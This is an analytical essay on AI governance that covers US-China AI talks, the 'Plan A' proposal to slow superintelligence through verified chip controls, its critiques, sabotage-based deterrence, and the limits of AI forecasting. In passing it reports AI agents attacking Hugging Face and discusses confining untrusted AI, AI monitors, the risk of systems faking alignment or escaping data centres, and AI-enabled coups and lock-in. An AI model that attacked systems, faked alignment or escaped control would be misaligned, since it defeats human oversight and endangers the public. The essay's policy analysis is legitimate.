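Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

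The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard this could be, since OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Washington could not have explained the attack during that week, and Beijing might have decided it was deliberate. The channel will therefore depend on how well the companies monitor their agents and how promptly they inform the American government.

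Trump also set a limit on cooperation. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". He thought America was at least a year ahead, and perhaps two, and said a country in the lead should not open up its technology. American confidence in a long lead had also made compromise harder in the 1946 talks on the Baruch Plan.

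But a long lead also weakens the case against slowing down. If America is a year and a half ahead, its companies could stop for three months and still be more than a year ahead. If stopping for three months is too risky, the lead must be much smaller than Trump thinks, or much easier to lose.

On 19 November, the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that the agreement was not in any written statement after the meeting. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

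Bessent described the agreement in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A ship's defences that shoot down missiles automatically might break the first version but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much a human must do. The second question matters because someone who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved but has little control.

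In November 2024, Xi and Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that both governments included it in their official accounts of the meeting. The 2026 understanding covers far more weapons but has much less official backing. It also does nothing to reduce the danger of a coup, because a ruler who personally commands a robot army would satisfy it.

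### Flexible or unprepared?

Clayton defends moving step by step, an approach similar to the one Lindblom described. He wants candid talks between the government and companies so that officials stay informed without "holding people back". He expects rules to develop through these talks, and points to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. But both agencies rely on more than dialogue, since they have legal powers to make companies or banks obey them.

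DeepSeek's success is a good argument for flexibility. Biden's reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which in 2023 seemed a reasonable way to identify the dangerous ones. DeepSeek then came close to the best American models with a small fraction of that amount. A government that had based its whole policy on the threshold would have been watching the wrong models. American policy has also changed in response to events. In 2025 the Trump administration wanted to leave developers alone, but by June 2026 it wanted to test their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes this change as greater caution.

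Critics doubt that these changes will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. A president can revoke an executive order, as happened with Biden's. Companies that expect to automate AI research by 2028 also have little reason to make expensive changes for a voluntary accord that the next administration might ignore.

The more serious criticism is that both governments are putting off the hardest decisions until a crisis. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told Voice of America that deadly mistakes by military AI will continue until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants governments to work out in advance how such an error could start or widen a war.

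Officials can prepare for an AI emergency without predicting what form it will take. Washington could settle in advance who may order a company to stop training, what evidence that person needs, and who decides when training may resume. It could also practise using the new channel with Beijing. In April 2025, Xi called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI, so he seems to accept the principle, but outsiders know little about how China's systems would work.

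Preparing emergency powers is risky because a president could use them against a company that had merely annoyed him. But if nobody settles their limits beforehand, frightened officials will have to invent both the powers and the limits during the emergency. In Barak's pessimistic scenario, the government takes the best AI away from everyone except the laboratories and the security agencies during such an emergency.

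## Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that "nobody has a plan" in case AI turns out to be as powerful as some expect. People suggest regulating a little more or a little less, or reacting to problems as they come up. But regulators need to know what they are aiming for, and he doubts that most people can even picture AI going well.

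Alexander was introducing *AI 2040: Plan A*, an attempt to fill this gap. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026, and he had helped a little with the writing. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group calls the new one a recommendation, not a prediction. *Plan A* assumes that America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave realistically, which includes cheating when it suits them.

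Alexander justifies publishing such an ambitious plan with the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then decides what comes next. That argument applies to any such plan, including a plan for a coup. It got a small test when OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, two days after Axios' *First look* reported Plan A's launch. By the end of September, the White House had responded with a one-page voluntary accord that looked nothing like Plan A. A much worse crisis might have a different result.

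### From a deal to a handover

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, explained the winner's options to Lawfare.

| Plan | What America does |
|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence as fast as it can |
| C | Slows down by a few months but stays ahead of China |
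| B | Slows down and also holds China back, by sabotage if necessary |
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each side can verify |
| S | Agrees with China to shut AI development down |

Under Plan A, the two governments first take control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, so the governments can order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and can send inspectors to check.

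The two countries would then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records should lead to many of the others. Plan A estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The chips would go into licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors could see what the other was doing. The monitoring equipment is not ready, but Alexander thinks it would take only a year or two to develop. Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, but not the models themselves or their customers' conversations.

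From the early 2030s, existing companies train better models, up to a limit on capability that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, the governments stop raising the limit. Billions of these AI systems then work on how to align superintelligence. Plan A doesn't assume that people can trust these systems, so it relies on confining them. Connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards would search visitors for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies would watch for suspicious behaviour.

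Under Plan A, governments would give AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons once researchers are very sure they have solved alignment, perhaps around 2040. Presidents would still make everyday policy, but the AI would refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. AI would advance to superintelligence only after this handover. If alignment is still unsolved, the halt can continue indefinitely, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

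Plan A also provides for the deal breaking down. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily reach them, and each country would hold switches that disable the other's chips. Under this arrangement, which Plan A calls mutually assured compute destruction, if one side began racing again, both would lose their new data centres and return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

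Plan A therefore has a goal, steps towards it and a provision for failure, which makes it more complete than anything the American or Chinese government has published. But the people who proposed it have no power to carry out even the first step.

### Why the hidden chips set a deadline

China might hide the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors can't find and use them to develop the most dangerous military AI it can. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. The open projects have to solve alignment before then.

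In the discussion under its announcement, the AI Futures Project assumed that a secret project would have the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. The world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research, so the secret project would have about 1/200 of the world's research computing power. Kokotajlo guesses that research goes about three times slower with a tenth of the computing power. Extending that guess to 1/200 gives a rough estimate that work that would otherwise take a year would take about 12 years.

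Plan A gives other reasons not to delay for too long. Arms-control treaties seldom last more than a few decades. Chips and training methods also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, inspectors will be unable to find every project.

### Nine times as big in ten years

The economy would keep growing even if AI stopped at human level, because AI and robots could build more AI and robots. In Alexander's example, America's economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. The ratio of America's economy to China's therefore rises by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 2, or 1.25, each year, and by 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, over ten years. If the two started out equal, America would then be more than nine times as big and could easily crush its rival. With growth rates of 3% and 2%, its lead after ten years would be only about 10%.

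So a deal that covered only AI research would not keep the peace. In the scenario, the two governments confine AI-run industry to special zones both can monitor, and countries limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work. The rest live on a dividend that starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Alexander calls this part of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy".

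### What has to go right

At least eight things must happen for Plan A to work as written:

- An American president decides to slow AI down and offers China a deal in time.
- China's leaders accept.
- Engineers finish the monitoring equipment, and it resists attempts to fool it.
- Hidden chips stay few, and nobody finds a way to build superintelligence with so little computing power.
- Both governments keep the deal for a decade or more, through changes of leader.
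- AI systems as clever as the best experts don't escape from their data centres.
- Those systems help to solve alignment instead of faking it.
- Governments share the new wealth with people who have lost their jobs.

If each of these had an 80% chance and they were independent, there would be about a 17% chance of all eight happening. They are not independent, since a government that feared AI enough to sign the deal would also be more likely to keep it.

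*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, whose own scenario has nobody in charge. He first thought the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right, but then decided that the problem is simply very hard and that this is the best plan anyone has for it. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, adds that even a partial or badly executed version would help, because inspections and openness are useful without the rest of the plan.

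80,000 Hours reports that the authors themselves give something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe if it does. After the Hugging Face attack, he raised his estimate of the chance that governments would choose Plan A from 15% to 18%. Combining his figures gives about a 15% chance that governments adopt the plan and it avoids catastrophe.

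### Cheaper algorithms

Inspectors who count chips can't track new ideas in the same way. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may tell each other, as they do for nuclear weapons researchers. Plan A would instead make companies publish their methods.

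The authors replied that companies will invest less in new algorithms if competitors can copy them immediately, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. But Romeo Dean, another author, has conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators.

Another reader doubted that regulators could. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that makes its AI subtly cleverer. In his scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern that a floating data centre would harm fish. By the time it persuades the president to act, companies in several countries have copied the method. He thought such regulation would at most halve the speed of progress, and would rather destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. Kokotajlo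 said that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project would gain more from its hidden chips if nobody else had any.

### A faster race if the deal breaks down

Tom Davidson, the first author of the coup report, is sympathetic to Plan A but worries about the chips that would pile up while it lasted. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares them to firewood stacked in a city trying to keep out a fire. Computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, AI could improve itself much faster than if there had been no deal.

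The speedup depends on how much AI research gains from extra computing power. Davidson cites Plan A's estimate that ten times the computing power makes research five times as fast, while Kokotajlo told Lawfare his guess was three times as fast. The table applies both figures to a leap to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Deal collapses in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Time needed, at three times per tenfold | Time needed, at five times per tenfold |
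|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 4 to 5 days | 14 hours |

The higher estimate makes hidden chips less worrying, since a secret project with 1/200 of the world's research computing would need about 40 years, instead of 12, to do a year's work. But it also makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Plan A can't use a high estimate to dismiss cheating and then a low one to dismiss Davidson's argument.

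Plan A relies on compute destruction to prevent such a race, but Davidson doubts that a government would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to fire first and suffer retaliation. Here, the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a cheat. If America broke the deal, China could destroy America's new data centres only by losing its own. Both sides' chip factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, or America could quickly rebuild. In the scenario's 2040, this destruction would reduce China's computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth.

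Kokotajlo defends the switches by arguing that frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that switches are less likely to start a world war. This is a good reason to have the switches, but it doesn't show that anyone would use them within days. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. Governments would then have to trust AI with such a big decision well before the planned handover. Davidson leans towards freezing the number of chips at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software, because it is easier to add chips later than to persuade people to destroy them.

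### Political will

Semafor's reviewer thought Plan A read "a bit like a fairy tale", with leaders setting aside politics and greed for the good of humanity. Others doubted that Canadian voters would welcome thousands of Chinese data centres, put there mainly because America could easily destroy them. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

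China might not want a deal either. Plan A predicts that it would accept one because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by another blogger, puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, America would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but it would help only if the American government noticed in time, and Trump thinks America is at least a year ahead.

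Kokotajlo now regrets that, in the scenario, hardly anything important happens in Washington until China agrees. He told Lawfare that America should probably regulate its own companies first, because voters want this anyway and China would be more likely to join a system that already existed.

### The cost of delay

Plan A might be an expensive mistake if superintelligence is not coming soon, or would be much less powerful than the plan's authors think. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, found the scenario so implausible that he hardly knew where to start. Alexander answers that the slow path would still be faster than most AI enthusiasts hope for, with cures for cancer by 2035. He says that if AI produces only a few clever gadgets in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this matters much.

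Plan A would be expensive even if AI never reached the level of the best human experts. The plan's limit at that level would then have no effect, but governments would already have moved data centres abroad, restricted chip sales and perhaps caused a stock-market crash. A cautious government might therefore begin with the cheap measures, such as monitoring equipment, which according to 80,000 Hours would add only about 0.1–1% to the cost of a data centre.

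Others think the delay is too short. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, expects that people working with AI on alignment will settle on wrong answers. He still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, and hopes that attempting it would persuade leaders to shut everything down.

### Central control as a danger

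Plan A is meant to spread power by letting companies in many countries catch up. But someone has to decide when to raise the limit and which research to ban, and the plan has no agreed procedure for this. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators approve and American ones object, so the US president calls Xi Jinping. They threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is to have regular Cuban missile crises. The Plan A author who replied thought that even this would be better than the present situation and invited readers to propose something better.

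Another of the critique's objections is that Plan A could enable surveillance. If businesses, politicians and engineers all depend on AI in data centres that governments inspect, those governments could read almost anything. Plan A would let some chips serve customers without keeping records, but only one chip in a million might have a firm guarantee of this.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander points out that the rules would cover specialised chips that cost around $40,000 each, not phones and laptops. People wouldn't need a licence for a laptop, but the questions they sent to an AI from it would still go to a data centre covered by the rules. The author who replied to the critique argued that surveillance would be worse in a race, when fewer companies and countries would have the best AI, and that Plan A could work with far more private use.

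One commenter objected that for any plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical one that doesn't, and the governments carrying it out would prefer the second. Washington and Beijing need the inspections to protect themselves from each other, but neither needs the privacy rules, so they could drop those rules and keep the deal. Outsiders could reduce this danger by insisting on privacy and a say for other countries before the inspections began, when the two governments might still need their support.

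### A strategy based on sabotage

A rival plan from 2025 doesn't need a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. According to the Center for AI Safety, America would deter rivals from seeking dominance through AI, keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, and invest in making chips at home.

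Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seems about to dominate the others with AI, they sabotage its project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run or, at the extreme, by bombing a data centre. The three think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Plan A's compute destruction is a more orderly version of the same idea. Hendrycks complained that the AI Futures Project had not cited it, and the project apologised and promised a footnote.

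Deterrence by sabotage needs fewer things to go right, since governments can threaten each other without trusting or even talking to each other. But they would have to know when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a project close to superintelligence may look like any other large data centre. Without inspectors, a government would have to rely on spies, and might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Even if the threats worked, the two countries would eventually have to agree either on how to build superintelligence safely or not to build it, possibly after years of sabotaging each other.

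## Whether AI would let rulers predict and plan

A government that tried Plan A or sabotage would need good forecasts, for instance of how long a hidden project would take to build superintelligence. Earlier planners often forecast badly. Groves expected the American atomic monopoly to last many years, and OpenAI's old board did not foresee that its staff would rebel. A small group with far better AI than anyone else might avoid such mistakes and carry out plans that earlier elites could not.

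The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the most extreme version of this idea in 1814, when he imagined an intelligence that knew where everything in the universe was and what forces acted on it. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Mathematical chaos is one reason even a superintelligence would fall short of this.

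### How small errors grow

In 1961, Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, was simulating the weather on an early computer. To look at part of a run again, he restarted the program with numbers from a printout. The computer stored six decimal places but printed only three, so he had entered 0.506 instead of 0.506127. At first the new weather matched the old. But the difference doubled about every four simulated days, and sometime in the second month the two runs stopped resembling each other at all. The program contained no randomness, so the rounding alone caused them to diverge.

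Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by a small amount δ. In a chaotic system, the error after a time t is roughly δe^(λt), where e is about 2.718 and λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster will accept. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

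T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day, where ln is the natural logarithm. If a forecaster knows the temperature to within 0.1 degrees and will accept an error of 3.2 degrees, the error can double five times before the forecast becomes useless, so the horizon is ten days. Measuring the temperature a thousand times more accurately adds about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000, and so extends the horizon by about 20 days.

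| First error | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 10 days |
| 0.0001 degrees | 30 days |
| 0.0000001 degrees | 50 days |

Extending the horizon to a year would require measurements more than 10⁵³ times better than those in the first row, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the Earth (about 10⁵⁰).

Real weather is even less predictable than this, because errors about small things, such as a single cloud, grow much faster than errors about large ones. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could set a fixed limit on how far ahead we can forecast the weather, however good the instruments. The limit seems to be about two weeks.

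### What chaos rules out

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an article for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. They assume it has as much computing power and memory as it needs and is limited only by the laws of physics. It still could not measure the world perfectly, because quantum mechanics prevents that. In a chaotic system, uncertainty about atoms can grow until it has visible effects, sometimes surprisingly soon. After that, even a superintelligence could not recover the lost information.

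Averages are often easier to predict than single events. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson point out that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns, although in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

They also think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. The evidence for this is much weaker. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or non-chaotically, and nobody knows which better describes a whole brain.

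In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter said that a good AI adviser would make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. For example, a couple planning an outdoor wedding can hire a tent because they can't know what the weather will be in three months.

Applying the formula to a society is only an analogy. To apply it literally, someone would have to list the quantities that describe the society, find the laws by which they change, and measure λ, which nobody has done. Unlike the weather, people also react to predictions about themselves, as Merton pointed out. And some social processes shrink errors. For example, a shop that sets its price slightly too high loses customers and lowers it.

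Small events can have large effects on history. In June 1914, the Austro-Hungarian heir's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped close to one of the assassins. But historians still disagree about whether a war would have come anyway, and the example doesn't show that errors in political predictions double at any regular rate. Studies in which researchers tried to predict people's behavior are better evidence.

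### Songs and schoolchildren

In 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment known as the Music Lab. On a website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

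All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, and the site assigned people to them at random. The worlds still produced different hits. One song, "Lockdown", ranked 26th among people who couldn't see the download counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. When the site listed songs in order of popularity, which made people copy each other more, the hits became bigger and harder to predict.

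Even with more knowledge of the songs or of average tastes, no one could have predicted in which world "Lockdown" would become a hit, because that depended on who happened to arrive early. But someone watching the counts could have made a much better forecast after the first few hundred visitors.

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether researchers could predict what would happen to individual families. Salganik and many colleagues reported the results in 2020. They gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected from a child's birth until age nine. The teams could see six outcomes at age 15 for some of the families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and had to predict them for the others.

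The organisers scored the predictions with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors ÷ the squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With a score of 0.2, a model's typical error is only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average. The best models were only slightly better than a simple one that used four variables.

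A government that could read everyone's messages and bank records would have much better data than these teams, and 4,242 families is a small sample for machine learning. But hundreds of researchers using complicated methods barely outperformed a model with four variables, so a cleverer AI system with the same data would probably not have done much better.

Rulers can often plan without predicting what each person will do. An insurer doesn't know whose house will burn down but can estimate how many will, and a finance ministry can plan a budget in a similar way. Averages are less useful for planning a coup, because its success may depend on what a single general does.

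### AI forecasters catch up with the best people

Some people are much better than others at predicting political and economic events, and researchers call the best of them superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead. So skill can let people predict social events much further ahead, though it can't do the same for the weather.

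On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The online forecasting contest had hundreds of entrants, and its questions covered matters such as the price of oil and whether governments would restrict data centres. AI systems also came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, so people outside a rich elite can still afford good forecasting.

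The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. In the spring of 2026, according to Metaculus, the two teams answered 99 questions in common, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. The table shows the bots' average score per question. A negative number means the professionals did better.

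| Tournament | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

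The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July, using a different set of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial stake in the comparison. But the institute itself had acknowledged that the human data was old and planned to collect more that autumn.

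Good Judgment also suspected that AI was copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects the odds. The test gave forecasters the market price for many questions, and one earlier model's answers matched those prices almost perfectly. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), found that none of 527 entries, human or AI, demonstrably beat the price they had seen. An AI helping a ruler with a secret plan would have no market price to copy.

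Planning also requires different kinds of forecast from most of those in the contests, and Scott Alexander discusses several in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A ruler wants conditional forecasts of what will happen if he does something. About a year before that piece, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. He also needs to know what his action would cause. If riots usually follow curfews, the curfews may be causing the riots, or governments may be imposing curfews because they expect riots.

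The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what that decision caused, which nobody can do with a real country.

Long-term forecasts are also untested, because AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself, which anyone planning the arrival of transformative AI would depend heavily on predicting. Alexander's list of failures includes a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year.

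AI has already made forecasts much cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. If conditional forecasts become reliable, a ruler could compare thousands of possible policies before choosing one, which no earlier elite could do.

### Steering without seeing far ahead

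A ruler may not need to predict very far ahead, because control depends more on feedback than on foresight. A driver can cross a country without predicting every gust of wind, because she corrects the car when it drifts. In the weather example, an error left uncorrected for 60 days doubles 30 times and grows about a billionfold. If someone could measure and correct it every two days, it would at most double between corrections.

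Chaos can even make control easier, because small pushes have large effects. In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how tiny, well-timed adjustments could keep a chaotic system in a regular pattern. Likewise, a strong chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict which moves the beginner will make.

Chile's use of telex machines during the truck owners' strike was a modest example of control by feedback. Advanced AI could do this on a much larger scale by reading daily reports from every town, detecting shortages or protests while they were small, and proposing responses within hours. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce could also be fairly sure that it would carry out those responses.

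But feedback works only if the ruler notices a mistake in time to undo it. It also works badly when results are slow, as when someone turns a shower up too far because the hot water is slow to arrive, and then gets scalded. A ruler would still need foresight for decisions such as starting a war or releasing a superintelligence, which may leave no chance to correct a mistake.

### Making people easier to predict

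Rulers can also change society so that there is less to predict. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott called this making a society "legible", meaning that officials can see, count and tax it. States gave people permanent surnames, standardised weights and measures, and drew maps showing who owned each field. These changes made governing much easier, and some also helped ordinary people.

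Scott's best-known example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single kind of tree so that they could calculate how much timber they would get. The new forest matched their tables better than the old one had, and the first generation of trees grew well. The second did much worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away undergrowth, dead wood and variety that had kept the soil healthy but that their tables left out.

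AI might reduce the need for this kind of simplification, since it can work with messy records. It could also help a ruler impose such simplification by deciding what people read or which groups may meet. The Music Lab's researchers tried something similar in a later experiment with 12,207 people, telling visitors that the least popular songs were the most popular and vice versa. The false figures gave the researchers only partial control over what became popular, and made the site less useful. Most songs rose or fell in popularity as the figures suggested, but the very best recovered in the end, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

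Suppression causes a similar problem, because frightened people hide what they think. An AI system trained on their public behaviour would have few examples of open dissent from which to predict a revolt. Officials hide things too. During China's Great Leap Forward, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, and the central government took grain that people needed to survive. By many estimates, about 30 million people starved.

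A ruler might accept these drawbacks if he cared more about staying in power than about how well the country did. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AI could make such rule last. Dictatorships have usually changed because rulers die, successors want different things, and subordinates interpret orders in their own way. An institution run by AI could avoid all this by storing many digital copies of its goals and checking them against each other.

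If three copies of a piece of data each have an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that at least two are corrupted is only about 0.03%. More copies and frequent repairs can make the risk negligible. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an AI-run institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, provided that AI systems do what their makers intend and that most of the world's economic and military powers support the institution at the start.

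This kind of lock-in requires very little prediction because the institution only has to deal with threats as they appear, but it would have to deal with nearly all of them. To have even a 50% chance of lasting a million years, it could have no more than about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of failing in any one year. Accurate copies keep its goals from being forgotten, but an enemy with equally good AI could still threaten it.

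### Rivals with AI of their own

If several governments and companies have similar AI, each will use it to discover and frustrate the others' plans, much as two equally strong chess programs usually draw. An accurate forecast may become wrong within hours because somebody has acted on it. AI forecasting is already spreading among governments and companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, and that a founder of another firm, Preseen, worries that Russia or China may have better systems.

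Weaker opponents can sometimes protect themselves by being unpredictable. Someone who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors will lose only a third of the games on average, even to a superintelligence. A convoy can choose its route by rolling dice. But this works only when the options are about equally good, and a small army facing a much larger one doesn't have many good options.

So the size of the lead matters a lot. A group years ahead might outplan everyone else as easily as a chess program beats a beginner, but a group a few months ahead would face rivals who could understand most of what it was doing. In late 2026, when one man with a couple of thousand dollars could win the Metaculus Cup, nobody had a large lead in forecasting. This could change if a company kept its best model to itself.

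### When information is not the problem

Better forecasts help only if somebody uses them. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. The police reported that discontent was growing, even among party members. The ageing leaders did little in response, and their government collapsed within months. The American government, too, had plenty of evidence in the 1960s that the war in Vietnam was going badly. Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, suggests in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that using forecasts may now be harder than making them.

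The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a broader argument of this kind in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*. He criticises the belief that AGI will soon make most of the civil service unnecessary, and thinks this belief encouraged the Trump administration's deep cuts in 2025. People who believe this tend to see a bureaucracy as a machine for carrying out the leader's orders, and to blame its human staff when the orders go wrong.

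Farrell thinks government is difficult mainly because people want things that conflict and can't be measured on a common scale. An American job-creation agency of the 1930s, for example, had to choose between giving unemployed people immediate help and spending in ways that would revive the economy. With more information, its officials could have learned what each choice would achieve, but they would still have had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other. Officials at every level make choices like this, and they often change their goals as they learn what is possible.

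AI would also lose information in new ways. Any summary leaves something out, and statistical models tend to do worst on rare, unexpected cases. In China, the central government has often judged provincial officials by economic growth, and some have falsified their figures. If their superiors start to rely on AI summaries of local reports, these officials will learn to write reports that the AI summarizes favorably.

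Farrell accepts that AI could be useful to governments. It could combine records now held in separate offices, which would ease part of the problem of scattered knowledge that Hayek described. It could also translate between army and navy jargon. He expects the result to be a mess, partly like today's and partly different, and he cautiously bets that rulers will control it less well than they hope.

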